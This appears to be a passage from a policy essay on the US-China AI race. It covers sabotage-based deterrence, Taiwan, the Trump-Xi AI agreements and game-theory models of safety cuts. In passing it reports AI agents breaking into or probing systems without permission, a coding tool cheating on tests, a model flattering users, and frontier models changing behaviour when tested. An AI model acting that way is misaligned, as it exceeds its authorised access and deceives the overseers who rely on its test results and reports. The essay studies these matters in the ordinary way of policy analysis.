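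Citing a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, he adds that a country that already had AGI might also attack, to stop its rivals from getting it. An American government that believed its lead was about to vanish could apply the calculation above to an attack on Chinese data centres.

On this evidence, a missile attack on a data centre looks unlikely while leads are a few months long and nobody has shown that they are decisive. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because it requires few resources and the attacker can deny it.

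### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta chief AI officer Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power dares to strike first because the other could destroy it in return. The three propose an equivalent for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country would not try to build superintelligence to dominate others because it would expect them to sabotage the project.

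They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic attacks:

1. Spies read an AI company's messages and find out what it is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs, damage chips or steal model weights.
3. Open cyberattacks knock out a data centre's cooling or its power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The attacker widens the conflict, for instance by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

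They consider the fourth step probably unnecessary. They also think no country could protect itself well enough to ignore these threats. Nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in all, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024 would, in their view, be visible to satellites and would provoke an attack.

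The proposal is unusual among strategies for the race because it doesn't need a treaty or much trust. It does need four other things:

- Each government can see roughly how far its rival has got.
- It can stop the rival's project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- The rival believes that it would do so.
- An attack on an AI project doesn't grow into a general war.

#### Seeing

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would give spies access to most companies. But a spy who read a laboratory's messages might still not know how close it was to superintelligence. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, notes in her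 chapter of the same collection that AI has no equivalent of missiles that a satellite can count, because progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters.

The danger of error is greater because, as Hendrycks and colleagues write, a project becomes a target "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". They present this as a source of stability, but it also means that the most nervous government, with the worst information, decides when to attack. They suggest that countries let in inspectors, or AI systems that would examine a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to agree, since inspection is better than attack. But the inspecting AI doesn't exist yet, and the attacks might start before it does.

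#### Stopping

Most sabotage would only delay superintelligence. A company whose training run fails still has its researchers, their ideas and, if it has kept copies, an earlier version of the model. If an attack ruins one American project, several others remain. Nuclear retaliation does more lasting damage because it destroys cities that take decades to rebuild.

The attacker may only need to cause a delay. If China is six months behind, sabotage that delays every leading American laboratory by six months would let it catch up. But the race would then resume with both sides angrier, and the attacker would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the Americans pulled ahead.

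Good security also works against the plan, because protecting American models well enough to keep thieves out would make sabotage harder too. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the superpowers agree not to build heavily fortified data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Mueller thinks leaving American AI open to attack might reassure China, but he doubts that the government could easily arrange it, because private companies own most of the data centres, many of which duplicate one another. He also points out that a country can't fully protect its AI while also leaving it exposed to reassure its rival.

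#### Being believed

A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but some of the most useful kinds of sabotage depend on secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable, which gives cover to a hacker who quietly makes a model worse. A company that blames the bad result on its own engineers, however, learns nothing about what China will do next time. A government could advertise its general readiness to sabotage and keep each operation secret, but its rival would have to guess how much it could do.

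The leading country might make the opposite threat, to punish a saboteur by destroying its AI projects in return. But a country that is losing the race might gladly accept that exchange, which Mueller, drawing on a 2025 commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable than AI, and the more drastic the threat, the less believable it is as an answer to a hack. Drawing an exact line helps a little, but the other side then knows how far it can safely go.

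Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". Events in 2026 don't support this very well. American companies are openly trying to automate AI research, and Anthropic publishes the share of that work its AI leads. If they feared Chinese sabotage as much as the theory requires, they would presumably be more discreet or more hesitant. OpenAI and Anthropic did interrupt some of their work this year, but they did so because their own agents had misbehaved. Perhaps the threat of sabotage will deter companies only once a project looks much closer to superintelligence.

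#### Keeping it small

Governments that can tell a warning from the start of a war are less likely to overreact, so Hendrycks and colleagues want the steps by which attacks would escalate to be common knowledge. They also want countries to build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill few people. But the lower death toll might also make an attack more tempting. Mueller mentions the opposite approach, placing likely targets near civilians so that the other side expects a harsher response. He thinks big wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be, while small, deniable attacks look safe and can escalate.

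Deterrence by sabotage is a reasonable description of what frightened governments might do, and a warning against a crash programme that tries to win outright. It is less convincing as a plan for keeping the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba before they settled into nuclear deterrence.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps takes those crises as evidence that uncertainty is the main danger. Between 1945 and 1962 neither superpower knew much about what the other could do or would tolerate. She thinks the most dangerous period for AI will be the years before AGI arrives, when everyone expects it and nobody knows who is close, so getting through them quickly could make the world safer. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and make fewer mistakes.

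Her argument depends on countries being able to watch one another's progress, for example through published test results and the size of their computing clusters. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that hides its work can gain on one that doesn't. A race makes secrecy more attractive, so the speed she wants may reduce the openness her argument depends on.

Clear information would calm Chinese leaders only if it were good news for them, such as evidence that the American lead was worth little, which would lower *b* in the formula. If they could see that American AI was improving itself and that their own would never catch up, *b* would rise towards 1, and they would know that time was against them. Secrecy might then be safer, at least for a while. Mueller is also sceptical about the forecasting, because so many things affect a decision to go to war that he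 expects predicting one to be among the hardest problems for AGI.

If AI levels off before AGI, the uncertain period that Kreps wants to shorten might never end. Governments would keep suspecting that a rival was about to break through, and racing harder would not resolve that suspicion. The openness she recommends would then be more useful than the speed.

### Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. A war there is the most obvious way the AI rivalry could become a military one, even if AI played no part in starting the war. Mueller warns that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.

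The race could also affect whether a war begins. If the United States stopped receiving new chips, then at the present pace of growth it would have about half the compute it could otherwise expect after seven months, and about a quarter after 14. If a blockade or invasion closed Taiwan's chip factories, factories elsewhere would make up some of the difference, but American AI would still slow a great deal, without any attack on the United States itself.

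China would suffer too, since some of its own AI runs on chips made in Taiwan. But the better American export controls work, the less China has to lose. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy while China tries to build its own supply. China could withstand the destruction of the Taiwanese factories if it made its own chips, but Bessent thinks it is probably many years from that point.

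The race might hasten a war in a second way. If Beijing expects AI to make American forces much better at finding and sinking ships, it may prefer to invade before that happens. This doesn't require superintelligence, or even a belief in it. A plateau in AI progress would ease the pressure to invade early, because China could then expect to close the gap.

None of this means that Xi Jinping is planning a war over chips. He has many other reasons to want Taiwan, most of them much older than AI. But he treats Taiwan as the most dangerous issue between China and the United States. At the Beijing summit in May, he told President Trump that the dispute could lead to conflict, according to The Standard's *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade Iran* (2026). The White House's summary of the visit didn't mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China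 visit highlights trade deals*. Trump has called American arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip", and in early September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Holding back weapons may calm Beijing, but it could also persuade it that the United States would not fight.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

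Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. AI became a main subject at the second meeting, in Washington in late September. They agreed there to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

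The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains, so the name does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense. The Chinese government calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

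Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi repeated his call for human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Each side can read an offer to talk as weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing its lead.

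#### The incident channel

The channel is the agreement most relevant to preventive attack. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack and respond. A quick explanation through the channel might prevent that if Beijing believed it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel can work, each of the two governments would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and probably hire technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on events that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks,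 and thinks anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

A hotline is more useful for accidents than for sabotage, because a government that had secretly damaged a rival's training run would deny it there too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

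#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they hugged and held hands but made little progress on technology.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account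 but much vaguer. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It goes beyond the understanding that President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the wider scope makes it harder to define. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target that a computer has picked is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

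Bessent treated the understanding as separate from the race. "We must stay ahead," he said in the same interview, and he called Chinese models dangerous. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" that day and then repeated his line that "whoever wins SI wins". Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI could do for its military power, because an insecure rival may believe it. He concedes that the government has less influence over these beliefs than companies trying to attract investors do. But a president's remarks still have some influence in Beijing, and Trump's line encourages the belief on which the case for a preventive attack rests.

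The two governments have announced no limits on the size of training runs, the automation of AI research or the amount of compute either country can build. They have not promised to leave each other's data centres alone or agreed on what would count as a threatening project. The rule about human involvement would not prevent an attack on an AI laboratory if a person ordered it.

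## Does racing make developers cut safety?

A race could end badly even if nobody attacks a data centre. Testing a new AI model and fixing the problems found takes time, so a developer that fears coming second has a reason to do less of both. Researchers have used game theory to work out when a rational developer would cut back. These game-theory models are simple enough to check by hand, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 gives some idea of what they leave out.

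### How a close race erodes safety

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

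Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* measures how much the follower minds losing. The follower will therefore cut its safety to win whenever *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader will lose if it chooses more safety than that.

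With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity is 0.25, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. If it is below 0.2, the leader takes every precaution. Amodei wants breathing room for the same reason, since a longer lead allows more safety. But in this model, reducing hostility between the rivals does just as much good, and rushing to widen the lead may increase hostility.

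In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, two exactly level teams abandon safety altogether, however mild their enmity. This result is too extreme to be a forecast. It follows from assuming that the slightest advantage guarantees victory and that a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In the same model, adding more teams can increase the danger, and the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another.

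The finding about information casts doubt on Sarah Kreps's hope that openness would calm the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies the question further, using a model in which states trade safety for performance while developing a military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. In the model, a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Learning about rivals reduces competition if the states turn out to be far apart, but gives them more reason to cut corners if they turn out to be close. Better estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models might therefore reassure both governments or alarm them, depending on whether they consider a six-month gap large.

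In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a country that is behind uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is very capable and the rivalry is bitter.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to a choice between two speeds. Two countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. Each country is better off accelerating, whatever its rival does, when

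(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose the country that finishes first gets 10 and the other gets 2. Countries moving at the same speed have even odds, and a slow country has a one in four chance against a fast one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected payoff by 2, before subtracting the harm that acceleration does to both countries. If that shared harm is 1, two slow countries get 6 each and two fast ones get 5 each, but a country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3. Both therefore accelerate and end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared harm is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so neither country has a reason to accelerate unless it expects the other to. This is close to what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

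In this model, a country can't make itself safer by slowing down alone, because a single fast country imposes the whole cost, *c*, on both. Slowing down only reduces its chance of winning. The best reply to a rival that accelerates is therefore to accelerate, even if *c* is human extinction. This result follows from how Abraham and colleagues define the cost, and they note that it could change if two fast countries were more dangerous than one.

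They also let the race run for many rounds. AGI might arrive in any of them, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress. If *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, a shared slow pace is stable when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *R*,

where *R* is how much more a country earns from ordinary progress in each round by staying slow with its rival than by speeding up alone. In the example with a cost of 1, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, staying slow has to pay 1 more per round. If the chance is one in ten, it has to pay only 0.11 more.

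A distant AGI therefore makes restraint more attractive, but only if restraint brings some benefit in the meantime. Customers usually want the newest model, so a country that speeds up alone may well earn more, which would make *R* negative. Under the formula, both countries would then have a reason to hurry even if AGI is decades away. Each could make restraint easier to sustain by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

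Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will certainly build AGI, and they say that future work could drop this assumption. It is a large assumption for a government that doesn't know whether superintelligence is possible. They also give both countries the same beliefs about the prize and the danger, although much of the dispute between Washington and its critics is about those beliefs.

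### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows for a case that the RAND model rules out, in which a state pauses alone out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*.

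A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so if it wins there is none. Racing makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, the chance that a racing state beats a pausing one is

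1/(1 + e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)).

With *σ* at 0.1, that is 82 per cent.

Suppose the winner takes everything and *C* is 2, so that a catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5, since it gives an even chance of winning, which is worth 1. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.45, so a self-interested state would rather pause too. But if the rival races, racing is worth 0.125 and pausing is worth −0.06, so the state would rather race.

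For equal rivals with these values of *s* and *σ*, a mutual pause is stable when *C* is at least 2.59*W* − 1. Pausing is rational even against a racing rival when *C* is at least 9.86*W* − 1.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | *C* needed for a stable mutual pause | *C* needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.3 | Any | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | Any | Any |

Pausing alone is hard to justify because it does little to make the world safer. The rival wins 82 per cent of the time and still has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 per cent to about 12. The pause also cuts the pausing state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 18.

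The case for racing weakens as the prize, *W*, shrinks. When *W* is 0.3, a state that loses the race without a catastrophe still gets 0.7. Racing risks that 0.7 for a better chance of an extra 0.3, which is not worthwhile at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if a catastrophe leaves the state with zero rather than something worse. A government that thinks AI will give the winner only a modest advantage should therefore want to pause if its rival does. If it thinks the advantage is tiny, it should pause regardless. To justify racing, a government has to believe both that the prize is large and that losing control would not be many times worse than coming second.

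Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and his co-authors that reasoning similar to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In the model, such officials put *W* at 1 and *C* close to 0, and the two equally matched states would race.

#### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues call it Preemption when both states race, Trust when each pauses only if it trusts the other, and Safe Harmony when each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is ahead, what they call Subversion is also possible, in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

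Their formulas show how this could happen. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states chose the same pace, with *W* still at 1 and *C* at 2. If the leader pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning falls to 62 per cent, but the lower risk of catastrophe makes up for the loss. The follower's chance rises from 12 to 38 per cent, which is enough to give it a reason to race.

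American opponents of a pause expect China to race while America pauses. In the model, pausing is still the leader's best choice, even though it knows the follower will race. The leader will pause alone if it rates the harm of catastrophe above 1.35, while the follower will join only if it rates that harm above 3.56. An American government that worried only moderately about losing control could therefore rationally slow down first. But it would be accepting a 38 per cent chance of a Chinese victory, which few presidents would want to defend.

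### What the numbers depend on

A state that pauses in this model keeps developing AI, with the greatest possible care, and can still win. Roussel and colleagues' "moratorium" is therefore closer to Amodei's idea of pacing than to a ban. If a state that paused alone had no chance of winning, pausing would not be worthwhile at any value of *C*, because the risk of catastrophe would stay at 15 per cent and the state would lose its even chance of winning. The RAND model gives the same result for the same reason.

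A real ban would also change the calculation for a mutual pause. Let *v* be the value to each state of a world without superintelligence, and suppose that a state that broke the ban would be sure to win. The ban would be stable when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is at most *v*. If *v* is 0.5, *C* has to be at least 2.33, higher than the 1.59 in the table. The winner's advantage no longer appears directly in the formula, so the ban's stability depends on how good life without superintelligence would be. If AI that companies already sell could bring most of the benefits, *v* would be high and a ban would be easier to keep.

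The model also assumes that a state gains speed only by giving up safety. If racing carries a 2 per cent risk instead of 15, so that *s* is 0.98, a racing state wins only 55 per cent of the time against a pausing one. With *W* at 0.3, a mutual pause is stable at any value of *C* when the risk is 15 per cent, but requires a *C* of at least 0.36 when the risk is 2 per cent, because racing is less dangerous. The threshold for pausing alone falls from 1.96 to 0.63, because a state that pauses alone gives up much less of its chance of winning.

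A country might gain a lot of speed for little extra danger, for example by building data centres faster. If a racing state could take a 2 per cent risk and still have an 82 per cent chance of winning, the thresholds at *W* = 0.3 would be about 4.8 for a mutual pause and 24.6 for a lone pause. Racing would then be the better choice for many governments, even if the prize were modest.

In the levelling-off case, the table keeps the danger at 15 per cent while the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.1. But AI too weak to give its owner much advantage may also be too weak to escape its owner's control. If the danger falls along with the advantage, the case for racing weakens more slowly than the table suggests, and it may not weaken at all. The danger may not fall with the advantage, though, since an AI that could not defeat a nuclear power might still do a great deal of damage.

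The 15 per cent is uncertain. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or the permanent loss of control. Those surveys measure researchers' worry about advanced AI in general. The model requires a figure for the extra danger from racing instead of taking every precaution, and nobody has measured that.

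Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Raising it to 0.2 makes restraint easier, because the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16 when *W* is 1. But in their formulas, a higher *σ* only makes the result of the race more random. Someone always wins, so the formulas leave out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence.

### Rivalry between companies

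Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices. But in the United States, private companies decide when to train and release a model, and the leading ones are much closer to one another in the race than to Chinese developers. If close races between many teams are more dangerous, as Armstrong and his co-authors found, the pressure on these companies to cut safety should come mostly from other American companies.

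Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that companies already cut corners. He writes that companies once held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. More efficient testing could explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that if it explained all of it, companies would fix more known problems before release. He gives two examples of problems they didn't fix. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems.

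His examples show that companies release flawed products, but software companies did that long before there was an AI race, and nobody can observe how carefully the same companies would have tested without rivals. His evidence on security is better because he can compare it with the companies' own expectations. RAND researchers judged that the leading laboratories were years away from reliable protection against the most capable state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or a few years.

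By 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if a rival did. Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, its new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the strongest evidence that racing weakens safety commitments, because the company made its caution depend on its position in the race. It also fits what Armstrong's model predicts for a team whose lead has shrunk. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and the RAND model would support that argument. But the change removes the promise in a close race, which is when the models suggest safety is under the most pressure. However, companies don't always act as their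 promises imply, and within months Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work.

#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their own agents broke into or probed systems they had no permission to access. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

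The pauses show that developers don't always sacrifice safety for speed. Both companies paused during a close race, without waiting for each other or for Chinese developers to do the same. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in the same month as the first pauses. OpenAI also gave up sales by holding back a model it had already built.

One explanation is that racing too fast can slow a developer down. Abraham and colleagues mention, among the limits of their model, that hurried development might cause minor accidents, and that public anger could then stall progress. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and it may attack the developer's own network next. These harms fall mainly on the careless company, so it has a selfish reason to take more care. The catastrophe in the race models, by contrast,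 harms everyone, so each developer has too little reason to prevent it.

The pauses also set developers back much less than fixing a serious safety problem might. If capability doubles every four months, stopping for two weeks leaves a developer about 8 per cent behind where it would have been. Amodei wants an extra year or two. At the same rate, a year's delay would leave a company with an eighth of the capability it would otherwise have had, assuming its rivals carried on.

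The companies also acted after a visible failure, so the pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't stop a company from reacting to one. They are much weaker evidence that a company would react to a danger that gives no warning, or to a model that behaves well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

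### Rivalry between countries

Competition with China affects AI safety differently, mostly through arguments about regulation. A national rule could reduce the pressure American companies put on one another by requiring them all to run the same tests. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments can sometimes stop a race to the bottom by regulating it, but that this is hard beyond their own borders. Opponents of regulation use that difficulty to argue against rules at home. The Trump administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and Speaker Johnson's warning about losing to China was also an argument against regulation.

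Critics of a moratorium make a similar argument. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. In a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote, it warned that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The warning is somewhat persuasive as an objection to a long unilateral ban, and Roussel and colleagues' own numbers show how much a country would have to fear a catastrophe to pause alone.

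The racing argument has much less force against ordinary safety rules. Suppose a law required two weeks of outside testing before each release, and the United States was six months ahead. Each model would come out two weeks later, so the lead in released models would shrink by about a twelfth. The delays would not add up, because the company could work on the next model during the tests. A law that limited the training itself would shrink the lead more.

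Nobody can show how many safety rules the United States would have if it were not racing China, because some politicians and companies would oppose regulation anyway. The clearest test of whether the race motivates opponents would be a rule that did not slow developers, such as a requirement to report incidents. If opponents still cited the race, their real objection would be something other than delay.

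#### What governments believe about the danger

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. They also cite the 28 countries that acknowledged catastrophic risks at the British summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards.

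Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, but the *C* in the model is that of the leaders who decide. According to Rendall and colleagues, a drive to cut federal staff early in 2025 led to the dismissal of most government employees who worked on AI, including its safety. The cuts were meant to save money and had little to do with China, but a government with a high *C* would probably have spared these employees. Trump's dismissal of warnings about AI also suggests a low *C*, while Xi's statements about loss of control suggest a higher one.

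Believing that the prize is large may do as much harm as being indifferent to the danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, including reviews that might catch a safety problem. People may be bolder in an exercise, when nothing is at stake, but the participants reacted much as players with a high *W* do in the models.

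#### Cutting people out of military decisions

Armed forces can also cut safety by giving people less time to check what machines recommend. Brundage expects warfare to become more automated because the disadvantage of being more cautious than other countries will become intolerable. He warns of a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market crash in which trading programs reacted to one another within minutes. Automated systems on both sides could respond to each other faster than any leader could follow and start a war that neither government wanted.

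Rendall and colleagues add that a country losing ground might be tempted to automate even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand, a partly automatic system to retaliate if an attack destroyed its leadership. A government that feared a person would be too slow could copy it without superintelligence.

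## Choosing a policy without knowing the ceiling

Congress and the White House have to decide on chip rules, research budgets and offers to Beijing before anyone knows whether AI progress will compound or level off. For each policy, they can ask how it would turn out in either case and whether a later government could reverse it.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Foreign Affairs, offer a method for doing this. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government. They argue that confident advice about AI rests on hidden answers to three questions:

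- Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stops for a long period and leaves systems excellent at some tasks and poor at others?
- Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using AI and copying American advances?

With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| World | AI | Copying | China | Main advice for Washington |
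|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a crash programme, tighten chip controls to the limit, talk to China about loss of control |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down if safety requires it, share access with allies |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for attacks that use AI |
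| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and get AI into wide use early |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread American systems abroad, perhaps by publishing safe models |
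| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment and make American systems the global default |

Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington consider a new Manhattan Project only in World One. Even there, it would have to choose between one secure project and several competing laboratories that might get results faster. In World Three, a single national champion would add little security, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. In World Two, the United States could safely slow down on its own while safety work caught up. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so World Two might not last long.

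The value of export controls depends on why copying is easy. Controls on American chips are almost useless if China has good chips of its own, but they still delay China somewhat if it relies on distillation or theft.

An official using this method would choose the most likely world as a base case and test each policy against it. She would then ask what could prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, above all World One, even if she thought those worlds unlikely. She would favour policies that work in several worlds or that she could reverse, and be wary of any that would do damage if her base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for developments on the three questions so that she could revise the odds. Sullivan described a similar attitude in a 2025 interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, saying the government had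 to plan for very powerful AI within a couple of years as a "distinct possibility", though not as a certainty.

The record so far supports World Four or World Eight as a base case. Chinese models have mostly trailed American ones by three to eight months, and Beijing's published plans put adoption first. The two worlds differ only in how capable AI can become, the question with the least evidence.

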